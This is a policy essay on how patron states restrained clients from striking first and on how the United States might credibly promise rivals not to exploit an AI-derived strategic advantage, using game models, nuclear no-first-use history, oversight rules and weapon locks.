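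The condition nearly restricted defensive preparations as well. Dayan wanted to call up only part of the reserves, because a full mobilisation before the first shot would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar replied that people would say so anyway, and that he would rather take the blame and win. Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves.

If Israel had broken its promise, the Americans would have had trouble judging whether it was acting in self-defence. Quandt wrote that morning, in *Memorandum From William B. Quandt of the National Security Council Staff*, that US intelligence still saw no sign of an imminent Arab attack. An Israeli strike at noon would have looked unprovoked, and if it had stopped the Arab attack, it would also have removed the best proof that one was coming.

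Israel's restraint did not convince everyone that it had not started the war. Egypt claimed that Israel had begun it with a naval attack. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, did not know about Kissinger's request and wondered aloud whether Israel's account was a cover story. The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the Pentagon's official history, reports his remark that if Israel had not started this war, it was the first time in 20 years.

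Kissinger also made Israel's promise not to strike first a commitment of his own. In *Report to the President*, Kissinger (1973) told Nixon that he had passed the promise to Egypt and the Soviet Union and had said that the United States would oppose any preemptive strike. He then told the Israeli embassy that "we have hereby undertaken a commitment". Breaking the promise would now have embarrassed Kissinger too. He had also let Egypt, whose forces were about to attack, know that Israel would not strike first.

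### The aid that followed

American help came slowly. Kissinger and Schlesinger expected Israel to win within days, and Kissinger wanted to send supplies quietly on Israeli civilian aircraft to avoid angering Arab governments. On 9 October the Israeli ambassador told him that Israel had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 tanks. Kissinger soon promised to replace the losses, but American military transports did not leave for Israel until 13 October. Over 33 days they flew 566 missions and carried 22,395 tons of weapons and ammunition. On 19 October Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion to pay for military supplies.

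Meir's restraint may have had little to do with this, though she could not have known that on the morning of 6 October. According to the Pentagon's history, officials argued mainly about the Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria, the threat of an Arab oil embargo, and how to gain leverage over Israel for the peace talks. Nixon said that Israel "must not be allowed to lose", and he might have said the same if Israel had struck first.

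Israel faced further conditions even though it had waited. *Partnership in disagreement* (Ben-Zvi, 2023) reports that the United States planned to replace Israel's lost weapons without changing the balance of forces on the Egyptian front, and that the White House threatened "to disengage from Israel".

### How much the American warning mattered

Historians disagree about how much the warning determined Meir's choice. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, calls Israel's restraint a political dictate that its leaders had imposed on the army long before the war. Meir also stood to lose a continued supply of American aircraft, which was part of the secret understandings she had reached with Nixon and Kissinger in December 1971. From mid-September 1973 some officers urged her to prepare for a first strike, but she had given Nixon her word, according to Just World Educational's *Abstract of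 Y. Kipnis contribution to 2023 Galen Jackson book*.

The documents may never settle this, because Kissinger often dealt with Meir through Israel's ambassadors without leaving a record (Quandt, 2023). The missing records make Kipnis's account harder to disprove, but they aren't evidence for it.

*Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* (Tsoref) agrees that Meir and Dayan held back to win American support. *Israel Knew of Imminent Attack Before Yom Kippur War, Did Not Strike* (Kerstein, 2021) describes a broader fear of international condemnation. *Adjusting Sights* (Blanga) accepts that the American factor was strong but argues that it later grew into "a myth", a word Blanga takes from Kissinger.

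Israeli leaders had an obvious motive for building such a myth. After a war that killed more than 2,000 Israeli soldiers, their decision to rule out a first strike would look better if Washington had left them no choice. But the minutes of the 8:05 meeting, taken before the first shot and before anyone needed an excuse, already show Meir and Dayan worrying about who would be blamed.

Bad intelligence explains less of the decision not to strike first. Israel's military intelligence had rated war unlikely the day before, and at 8:05 that morning its chief, Eli Zeira, still doubted that war would come. If he was right, a strike would have started an avoidable war. These doubts help explain why Israel mobilised so late, but Meir was by then preparing for war and still decided against striking.

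Israel also had military reasons to wait. Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft since 1967, and both enemies had Soviet missiles that could shoot down Israel's best planes. When Israel's air force attacked Egypt on 7 October, it suffered heavy losses and did little damage. A first strike might have achieved much less than Elazar hoped. But Meir told Keating that striking first would make things "much easier for us", so fear of failure was not why she held back.

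The best rival explanation is that waiting seemed to carry little risk. Israel now held Sinai and the Golan Heights as buffers, and its leaders were confident of winning even if the enemy moved first. If they had expected to lose hundreds of tanks in three days, the American warning might not have been enough to restrain them. Meir was soon "tormented by uncertainty" about the decision, according to Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*.

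### Israel under Iraqi missiles in 1991

In January 1991 the United States asked Israel for more restraint than it had in 1973. Iraq, under attack from an American-led coalition, began firing Scud missiles at Israeli cities, and about 40 landed over the following weeks. President George H. W. Bush wanted Israel not to retaliate at all, because Arab members might leave the coalition if Israel joined the war.

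Bush sent Patriot missile batteries with American crews, set up a secure line between the Pentagon and Israel's defence ministry, and had coalition aircraft hunt for the launchers in western Iraq. After the war Congress approved $650 million in emergency aid. During the war, Bush withheld the electronic codes that would have let coalition pilots recognise Israeli aircraft as friendly, and he refused to arrange a flight corridor. Israeli aircraft could still have flown to Iraq but would have risked a clash with American fighters.

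Those fighters and their radar would also have detected a breach almost immediately. Bush did not publicly name a penalty, though Israel risked losing American goodwill and aid. Moshe Arens, the defence minister, pressed for an operation against the launchers, but Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir kept Israel out of the war.

Iraq's missiles directly killed very few people, which made restraint much easier. Israel also probably would not have found launchers that the coalition had missed. A US Air Force survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. A chemical attack on Tel Aviv would have tested the condition properly, but Iraq never fired a chemical warhead.

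### South Korea and the march north

The United States gave Israel its conditions mostly by word of mouth, and they could change from one phone call to the next. It put its conditions on South Korea in writing in 1953 and 1954 because it did not trust the country's president.

Syngman Rhee wanted to unite Korea by force and opposed an armistice that would leave the North in communist hands. On 18 June 1953 his guards released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, which nearly wrecked the talks. American officers had drawn up a plan to remove him if he went further. President Eisenhower's envoy instead offered a defence treaty, economic aid and support for a larger South Korean army, and in July Rhee promised not to obstruct the armistice, though he refused to sign it.

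The treaty of October 1953 covers an armed attack on either country in the Pacific. The US Senate approved it with an understanding that neither side has to help the other except against an "external armed attack". The United States also has to defend only territory it recognises as lawfully under South Korea's control. If Rhee had marched north and China had counterattacked, the treaty would not have obliged the United States to defend him or any land he had taken.

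In November 1954 the United States and South Korea agreed that South Korean forces would stay under the operational control of the UN Command, which an American general led. In return the United States offered up to $700 million in aid for that fiscal year. American officers would have noticed if Rhee's army had prepared an invasion, and the army depended on them for fuel and ammunition.

Rhee kept talking about a march north but never ordered one, and he may never have meant to. Chinese troops remained in North Korea until 1958 and his army had little chance against them alone, while his threats had helped him get the treaty and the money. The condition more plausibly explains South Korea's restraint in 1968, when North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in his palace. Park wanted to retaliate but held back after President Johnson sent an envoy to dissuade him and offered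 $100 million in extra military aid.

Operational control did not stop every unauthorised use of the army. In 1961 Park had seized power using troops formally under the UN Command, which had not given permission. A coup takes a few thousand soldiers and one night, so it does not need the months of supplies that an invasion does.

### Taiwan and the return to the mainland

Chiang Kai-shek had lost China to the communists in 1949 and wanted to fight his way back from Taiwan. In 1953 the United States delayed a delivery of jet fighters until he promised to consult it before attacking the mainland.

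The defence treaty of December 1954 made this promise firmer. In notes exchanged eight days after signing, the two governments agreed that the use of force from territory under Chiang's control would be "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was "clearly an exercise of the inherent right of self-defense". Chiang also could not move jointly equipped forces away from Taiwan if that would substantially weaken its defence, so an invasion of the mainland would have broken the agreement as soon as the troops sailed.

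The word "clearly" made this self-defence exception less open to argument than many, but Chiang still exploited it by stationing about a third of his army on small islands within range of Chinese guns. Troops there could fight in self-defence as soon as China shelled them, and the United States came close to war over the islands in 1958. That October, under American pressure, Chiang declared he would rely mainly on political means to return to the mainland.

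In 1962, after a famine in China, Chiang Kai-shek prepared to invade. American advisers in Taiwan could see the preparations, and President Kennedy refused to support him. In June an American diplomat in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not back an attack, and that Chiang had promised not to launch one without American consent. Kissinger did much the same with Meir's promise 11 years later, so in both cases the United States itself told the enemy about the condition.

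Chiang never invaded the mainland, but he did send small raiding parties, some with American help, so the condition worked much better against an invasion than against raids. The main alternative explanation, as with Rhee, is that he lacked the ships and aircraft to land an army and keep it supplied. In August 1965 China sank two of his warships in a single night, which showed how difficult a landing would be.

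### Ukraine's weapons and Russian territory

The United States set limits on Ukraine to keep American weapons from hitting Russia itself, because it feared that Russia might respond by attacking a NATO country or using nuclear weapons. Russia had already invaded Ukraine by then, so the limits were not a ban on striking first.

In June 2022 the United States began sending HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, after Ukraine promised not to fire it at targets on Russian territory. The United States supplied rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres but refused at the time to send ATACMS, a missile that the same launcher can fire up to 300 kilometres.

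The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022 that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire such missiles, even if Ukraine got them from another country. If so, the United States was no longer relying on Ukraine's promise to restrict long-range strikes. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, at Russian airfields in occupied territory, so by then it had launchers that could fire them.

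Washington could also watch how Ukraine used the shorter-range rockets. The Washington Post reported in February 2023 that Ukraine needed coordinates that the Americans had provided or confirmed for most of its HIMARS strikes. A strike inside Russia without those coordinates would have been less accurate, and Russia would have announced it.

No published text set a penalty for a breach, but Ukraine could expect to receive fewer weapons if it committed one. In March 2025, the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Ukraine towards negotiations.

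The rule itself kept changing.

| Date | American position on strikes inside Russia |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | No strikes with American rockets |
| May 2024 | Strikes allowed near Kharkiv, against forces attacking from across the border, but not with ATACMS |
| November 2024 | ATACMS reportedly allowed, after North Korean troops joined Russia in the Kursk region |
| Spring to summer 2025 | A Pentagon review blocks ATACMS strikes, according to the Wall Street Journal |
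| November 2025 | Ukraine announces a new ATACMS strike on Russia |

Ukraine mostly kept to the limits on long-range missiles while lobbying loudly against them. It tested other American limits in August 2024, when it invaded Russia's Kursk region, partly with American vehicles and without telling Washington beforehand. The Pentagon said the invasion was consistent with its policy. The United States might have objected if the operation had gone badly or if Russia had retaliated against NATO.

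A shortage of missiles is a strong alternative explanation for Ukraine's compliance. Ukraine never had many ATACMS and had plenty of targets for them in occupied territory. American officials argued in 2024 that strikes into Russia would achieve less than Ukraine claimed, because Russia had moved most of its bombers out of the missiles' range. But Ukraine asked for permission repeatedly and used it within two days of the first reports that Washington had granted it, which suggests that the limit prevented some attacks.

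The condition covered only weapons the United States supplied, and Ukraine also built its own. In early 2024 Ukrainian drones began hitting Russian oil refineries regularly. American officials urged Ukraine to stop because they worried about fuel prices. President Zelensky answered that nobody could forbid Ukraine to use its own drones. In June 2025 drones hidden in trucks attacked bombers at Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. That year Ukraine also presented the Flamingo, a cruise missile with a claimed range of 3,000 kilometres. Washington had not supplied launchers for these weapons, so it had none to alter, and it could withhold little except intelligence and other aid.

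### Why some conditions held

Whether the client already had the means to finish what it wanted to start is a better guide to whether a condition held than written wording or the severity of the penalty. A spoken warning failed in 1967, and a very similar one held in 1973. Washington's threats were vague in nearly every case, and the one client that openly defied a warning got Phantom jets the following year.

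| Case | Could it finish without further American help? | What holding back seemed to cost | Did the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | Yes, in a short war | A closed strait and a costly mobilisation | No, after a short delay |
| Israel, 1973 | Its leaders doubted it | A harder start to a war they expected to win | Yes |
| Israel, 1991 | Only by risking a clash with coalition aircraft | Few deaths, with others hunting the launchers | Yes |
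| South Korea | No | A divided country | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | Exile from the mainland | Yes for an invasion, no for raids |
| Ukraine, long-range American missiles | No | Russian bases left intact | Mostly |
| Ukraine, its own drones | Yes | Russian oil income left intact | No, it ignored the request to stop |

This fits the waiting inequality, in which a patron can restrain a client only with support it has not yet given. The inequality also explains why a condition can stop an invasion but not a raid, since a raid ends before the client's supplies run out.

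The table's seven cases are too few to prove much, and in several of them the client's weakness could explain the result without any condition. Rhee and Chiang might not have attacked even without written conditions. Israel is the better test because it was able to attack in both 1967 and 1973. But between those years it had gained both American weapons and a buffer of captured land, so the comparison can't show which of the two made it wait in 1973.

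Dependence also changes over time, partly because of the conditions themselves. After the French embargo, Israel bought American aircraft and built its own fighters, and Ukraine developed drones and missiles that it can use without anyone's permission. A patron that uses its leverage to restrain a client should expect to have less leverage in the next war.

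## Why rivals doubt a promise not to strike first

Washington could restrain its clients because they needed supplies it had not yet sent. No foreign government has similar leverage over the United States, so rivals would need some other reason to believe American promises about how the country will use its own AI.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from promising its rivals that it will not strike first. A rival that fears a decisive American advantage may start a preventive war, which would do the United States severe harm even if it won. A believable promise of restraint would make that war less likely. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

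Rivals may fear a first strike even if private companies own the AI. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why the promise may not last

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might not hurt once the country has the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine worth 5 per cent of today's output would be only 0.5 per cent of the new output. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominates them may not need their cooperation. American voters might not object if breaking the promise seemed to benefit the country.

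Leaders and their aims can also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may want different things once domination becomes easy. No government has ever held that much power, so a president's past conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with it.

### What a penalty can achieve

Patell and Guest examine the promise with a game in three steps.

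1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It makes a promise and accepts a penalty m that falls due if it breaks its word.
2. The rival sees the promise and either attacks early, which costs each side c, or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the leading state gains the advantage and decides whether to overrun the rival.

An aggressive state gains V from overrunning the rival but then pays m. It keeps the promise only if

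V − m ≤ 0, or V ≤ m.

Suppose an aggressive state gains V = 50 by breaking its promise and striking first, but incurs a penalty of m = 60. Breaking the promise leaves it 10 worse off, so even this state keeps it. If m is only 20, breaking the promise leaves it 30 better off, and the promise fails. This is called tying hands, because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise.

With a penalty of m = 60, both kinds of state make the promise, since both prefer it to an early war. The promise doesn't show the rival which kind it faces, but the rival doesn't need to know. It is hard to find a penalty that will still be worth 60 after the shift in power, and someone able to collect it.

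A payment made in advance, which the state loses whatever it does later, works much worse. Let c, the state's loss from a war, be 10, and suppose that paying persuades the rival to wait. A restrained state will pay at most 10, the loss it avoids. An aggressive state will pay up to 60, because it avoids the same loss and then gains 50 by overrunning the rival. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so a rival that sees the payment cannot tell them apart. Spreading the payments over many years does not help if both kinds of state have to make them.

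Rivals can learn more from the costs a state pays in advance when it threatens to fight than when it promises restraint. Mobilising an army is expensive, and a state that is willing to fight has more reason to pay for it than one that is bluffing. But a state that intends to break a promise of restraint has the most to gain from being believed, so it also has reason to pay.

The model counts what a measure costs a country, but not how it changes the country's ability to attack. If the United States dismantled weapons it would need for a first strike, the loss of those weapons might reassure a rival, even though the wasted money would prove little.

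### How much doubt a rival can accept

The rival loses L if the leading state overruns it, and it puts the chance of that at p. By the earlier rule for fear of a surprise attack, with the value of peace set at zero, the rival attacks only if

pL > c, or p > c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 10, the threshold is 10 per cent, so a promise may prevent a war even if the rival does not fully believe it.

The rival will be overrun only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets it, and the United States chooses to use it. A rival that puts these chances at 60, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, sees a 15 per cent chance of being overrun and attacks. If American promises reduce the chance that the United States would use its advantage to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent and the rival waits, although it still thinks the United States might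 well break its word.

The threshold also depends on how likely an early attack is to succeed and how much the rival would lose in a war. If the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the American programme, the rival would attack only above 20 per cent. If the rival would lose 60 from a war rather than 10, perhaps because the war might turn nuclear, it would attack only above 60 per cent, even if the attack were certain to succeed.

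In the paper, p is the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage. If that chance were 2 per cent a year, it would pass 10 per cent in the sixth year:

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 0.11.

But Patell and Guest assume in this calculation that an aggressive government would break its promise. By their earlier result, it would break the promise only if V exceeded m. A change of leaders is therefore dangerous when the penalty was already too small, or when the new leaders want domination too much for the penalty to deter them.

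A promise only has to last as long as the danger does. If a rival expects to catch up within five years, it can accept a commitment that might weaken after ten.

### China's pledge

Nuclear powers have made no-first-use pledges since 1964, promising not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. Such a pledge is narrower than a promise not to strike first, because it allows a first attack with conventional weapons.

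On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". In April 2013 a Chinese defence white paper left the pledge out, and foreign analysts quickly asked whether China was abandoning it. The government reconfirmed it that month, as it had many times before, according to Kulacki (2014) in *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use*. *Security Assurances* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats the pledge and urges the other nuclear states to make one too.

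For decades, China's forces were consistent with its pledge not to strike first. It kept a small arsenal, stored most warheads apart from their missiles and trained its missile units to survive an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon's estimate of the arsenal then rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. A larger force is consistent with the pledge, since more weapons would survive an enemy's attack, but it also makes China more able to strike first. Sha Zukang, a retired Chinese disarmament ambassador, has called for the policy to be fine-tuned in response to American pressure, according to the South China Morning Post.

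### The Soviet pledge and the archives

In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the United Nations that his country "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", Time reported in *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. NATO put little trust in the pledge, partly because the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had larger conventional forces in Europe and could hope to win without nuclear weapons.

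Documents released after the Cold War seemed to justify the distrust. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) describes Warsaw Pact plans to use nuclear weapons first to forestall a Western attack. But the main documents it cites for these plans date from 1977 and 1978, so they cannot show that the Soviet Union broke its 1982 promise.

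The evidence from later years is harder to interpret. Heuser's *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (1993) uses East German archives to show that the alliance long rehearsed an offensive that would reach the English Channel within days. Exercises with simulated nuclear strikes continued until 1990. Neither a conventional offensive nor nuclear strikes in reply to NATO's would have broken the pledge. The exercises show that commanders kept the ability to use nuclear weapons first, but not that their government had decided to do so.

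Former Soviet officials gave another account to a Pentagon contractor. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published the contractor's 1995 study. The officials said that Moscow never intended to start a nuclear war, and that Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980. The contractor's analysts thought that readers of the East German files had confused pre-emption with a first strike. But pre-emption would still break the pledge, because a state that fires nuclear weapons at an enemy preparing to launch has used them first.

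The men interviewed also contradict each other. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, a missile specialist named Surikov said the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because informed leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond. He may have been describing the years before 1980. All of these men were speaking from memory about plans that reflected on their own careers, so what the Soviet Union would have done after 1982 is still uncertain.

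In 1993 Russia dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Its conventional forces had weakened and NATO's were now far stronger, as the Belfer Center points out, so the threat of first use had become more valuable. Rivals could have predicted this change without archival evidence. Moscow had kept the promise while it gave up little by doing so, and a rival will expect the United States to treat a promise about AI the same way.

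### NATO's failure to reassure Moscow

The Soviet Union was just as suspicious of NATO. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and parts of the Warsaw Pact's forces went on alert. According to Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, some Soviet commanders apparently wondered whether the exercise was cover for a surprise attack.

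This shocked Western officials, who had assumed that Eastern spies were reading NATO's secret plans and could see that the plans were defensive. Some Western governments had apparently left known spies in place for that purpose, believing Moscow would trust a stolen document more than a public statement. East German intelligence reported calmly on the exercise, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior figures in the Soviet military, intelligence services and Politburo feared a Western first strike that autumn, to varying degrees.

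Soviet officers had also seen satellite photographs of American missile silos. In interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, they recalled that the silos seemed too lightly protected to survive an attack, which suggested that the missiles were meant for striking first. They were partly right, since American nuclear war plans consistently included an option to pre-empt.

### Whether pledges change anything

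In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) tested how rivals responded to Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. They found that an adversary believes such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the pledging state's military is unable to use nuclear weapons first against it, and both conditions are rare. A decisive strategic advantage would make American promises especially hard to believe, because the United States would by definition be able to strike first, and it would be making the promise to rivals with whom it has bad relations.

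A pledge may still affect the armed forces of the state that makes it. After the 1982 pledge, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that the armed forces would put more emphasis in training on keeping a conflict from becoming nuclear, and that the pledge required tighter controls to prevent unauthorised launches. The former officers said that troops about to lose a nuclear weapons site to NATO had standing orders to destroy the weapons rather than use them. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a surprise attack slower to prepare and easier to detect by satellite.

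It is hard to tell how much the pledges shaped Chinese and Soviet forces and plans. China had too few missiles to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union, so it gave up little by promising not to try. The Soviet General Staff preferred conventional war in Europe because it expected to win one. Both countries may have made pledges that suited the forces they already had. Even so, once officers have trained for years to retaliate, a leader who wants to strike first needs time to draw up new plans and run new drills, and a rival may see some of the preparation.

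Even rivals that disbelieved nuclear no-first-use pledges did not attack. A nuclear war would have harmed them nearly as much as being overrun, so they would have had to be very sure of being overrun before striking first. The danger in the AI case comes from a rival that expects an early attack to do it much less harm than waiting.

### Rules that the United States could adopt

Patell and Guest suggest several institutional measures besides writing respect for sovereignty into the instructions of American AI models. None would be enough alone, but together they might bring a rival's fear below its threshold.

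| Measure | What a rival could see | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated no-first-strike policy | The text, if published | A new order from the president or the department |
| Consultation with Congress before an attack | The law, but not a closed briefing | Repeal, or an argument that the law does not apply |
| Tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes | The rules, but not the programmes | A change to policy, or to the law if Congress had acted |
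| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Their past statements and decisions | Replacing them |

The president could put a no-first-strike policy in a national security memorandum, or the department could put it in the standing rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may use force. Patell and Guest use "first strike" only for an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A policy that used their definition would still allow a raid like the one on Osirak. The policy could also be short-lived. The Biden administration's framework on human control of nuclear decisions appears to have lasted from October 2024 to June 2026.

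A law would be harder to reverse, but presidents have narrowly interpreted the existing legal limits on their use of force. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and the first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

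Bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023 would have given Congress a larger role, but none passed. The 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might last only an afternoon and involve no troops in combat. A useful law would have to cover the attack itself, however short. It would probably also need an exception for self-defence, which would reopen the argument over when an attack is imminent.

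Covert action is a larger gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members, and can keep the information from the full committees beyond 180 days. He can also skip advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day exception, and notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might involve force.

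The most worrying weapons would probably be in special access programmes, the Pentagon's system for protecting its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive some reporting on these programmes and brief only a few members of Congress and their staff. The paper proposes banning such waivers for AI-derived weapons and declaring that the United States would use them only in response to aggression. But better oversight would inform Congress, not foreign governments, which would still have to trust that Congress was watching and would object.

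### Is the promise too weak or too generous?

A future president could reverse almost all of these measures, but a public reversal takes time and gives rivals warning, as Russia's did in 1993. The warning is useful only if rivals can still respond, and they might not be able to once the United States had a decisive advantage.

Others object that reassurance concedes too much, an argument American governments have long made against a nuclear no-first-use pledge. The Congressional Research Service (2016) traces the refusal to make one to the Cold War, when Washington wanted to deter a Soviet attack on its European allies. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), the Obama administration reportedly considered and rejected a pledge twice. Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021) argued that a pledge would divide NATO, since Britain and France have not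 made one, and that words alone would not change an adversary's behaviour.

Those two objections conflict. If adversaries ignored the pledge, it would not weaken deterrence, although nervous allies might still take it seriously. The promise that Patell and Guest propose also concedes less than a full ban on first strikes. It rules out threatening a nation's survival but leaves the United States free to defend an ally, even by striking first on a limited scale, so it would also reassure a rival less than a full ban.

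The promise could also frighten the rival it is meant to calm, because a special rule for AI-derived weapons suggests that such weapons are close. Suppose a rival puts the chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage at 20 per cent, and the chance that it would then use it at 50 per cent, which gives 10 per cent overall. If the new rule raises the first figure to 40 per cent and lowers the second to 30, the overall chance rises to 12 per cent. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this danger, because a new rule is weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

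### Whether the advantage is attainable

Several of the researchers whom Patell and Guest cite doubt that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, by finding and destroying nearly every missile and submarine or by intercepting the missiles that survived.

Arithmetic supports the doubt. If a rival has 200 nuclear launchers and a strike destroys each with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is

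1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

At 99.9 per cent for each launcher, it is still 18 per cent. These figures assume that the launchers' fates are independent, but a new way of tracking submarines might expose all of them or none.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but that this could change by the mid-2030s. AI-assisted research might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so the leading country could build the necessary weapons faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. Rivals would see much of this construction, giving them time to hide more launchers but also a reason to attack early.

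*Demonstrating Restraint* does not appear to have drawn a detailed published reply, but the researchers it discusses had already taken opposing positions. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligent AI against them. If they are right, a promise is useless and only a balance of power will work. Burdette and colleagues wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year that AI probably would not cause the next big war. On their view, rivals are already well below the threshold, and the United States has less need to reassure them.

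## Locks built into weapons and chips

If rivals don't believe a government's promise not to strike first, the government might build that limit into its weapons. A first strike would then be physically impossible, or would automatically deprive the attacker of something it needs. Armed forces have locked weapons for decades, but mostly to restrain people other than the government that owns the weapons.

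### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a general might have used a weapon without orders or an allied government might have seized one. Later versions use codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Ten random guesses at a 12-digit code have a one in 100 billion chance of success.

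The lock does not restrain the president, because the codes are meant for carrying out his orders. Patell and Guest point out that it limits what an individual can do with the weapon, but not what the armed forces as a whole can do. A state gives up very little by installing it, and its enemies also benefit if no rogue officer can start a war. In 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union.

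A coded lock can restrain a state if another state holds the code. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons. Its engineers might eventually have replaced the locks, since they had the warheads.

Users who distrust a lock can also defeat it without removing it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for unlocking its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that other codes would not arrive in a crisis. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a missile. This doesn't quite contradict Blair, because no Minuteman had been launched in war and the code could have been set without being used.

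### Area limits

The Pentagon reportedly altered Ukraine's rocket launchers to limit their range. Software can set a more precise limit, known as a geofence, by comparing a weapon's position with a map. DJI, a large Chinese drone maker, used geofences for years to block flights near American airports. The limit depended on DJI, which controlled the software, and in January 2025 the company replaced the geofences with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

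Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American intercontinental missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. The software needs only the missile's position. An enemy or the owner can fake satellite navigation signals, but a weapon can also calculate its position from its own movements, which is much harder to disturb from outside. The owner could still enter a false starting point, so rivals would have to inspect that step too.

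A Minuteman missile that cannot enter Russian airspace cannot retaliate against Russia, so it would be useless as a deterrent. Limits on where a weapon can operate suit weapons whose legitimate uses are close to home, such as air-defence missiles or drones that patrol a border.

### Weapons that fire only after an attack

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can respond only to particular enemy actions. In *Engines of Creation*, he describes a space-based system that detects the launch of a thousand missiles, identifies it as an attempted first strike and tries to destroy them. Because the system fires only at massive flights of missiles, nobody can use it to attack a city.

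A purely defensive system can still make a first strike safer for its owner. An American shield, for example, could intercept the missiles a rival had left after an American attack. Drexler suggested making the system unable to distinguish one side's missiles from the other's, so that it would destroy American missiles as well, regardless of who had started the war. But an attacker could evade the system by keeping its launches below the system's threshold, or by using bombers or a cyberattack.

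Patell and Guest extend the idea to weapons in general, which would stay locked until sensors detected an enemy attack. Rivals would have to confirm that the lock worked, that nobody had tampered with it and that most of the American arsenal had one. Ten locked missiles would not reassure them if 400 others had no lock. The locks would not have to be perfect, because a rival would have less reason to attack early if an American first strike would probably fail.

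Some nuclear warheads already use a simpler version of this. They arm only after their sensors have registered the acceleration, free fall and re-entry of a real missile flight in the right order. These sensors measure what happens to the warhead, whereas an active shield would have to interpret events thousands of kilometres away.

### Assets in another country's hands

A state could also leave its weapons unlocked and use escrow, depositing something valuable with a third party that would keep or destroy it if the state struck first. If the state got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could house abroad indefinitely and still use remotely.

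The deposit has to be worth more than the attacker would gain, after allowing for the chance that the attacker takes it back. If overrunning a rival is worth V and the holder has a probability k of destroying the deposit in time, its value E has to satisfy

kE ≥ V.

With V at 50 and k at one half, E must be at least 100. The attacker would have to hit the rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than hitting the rival alone. But a small country might hesitate to destroy the property of a state that had just overrun a nuclear power. AI chips also lose value within a few years, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, though rivals could at least see if the shipments stopped.

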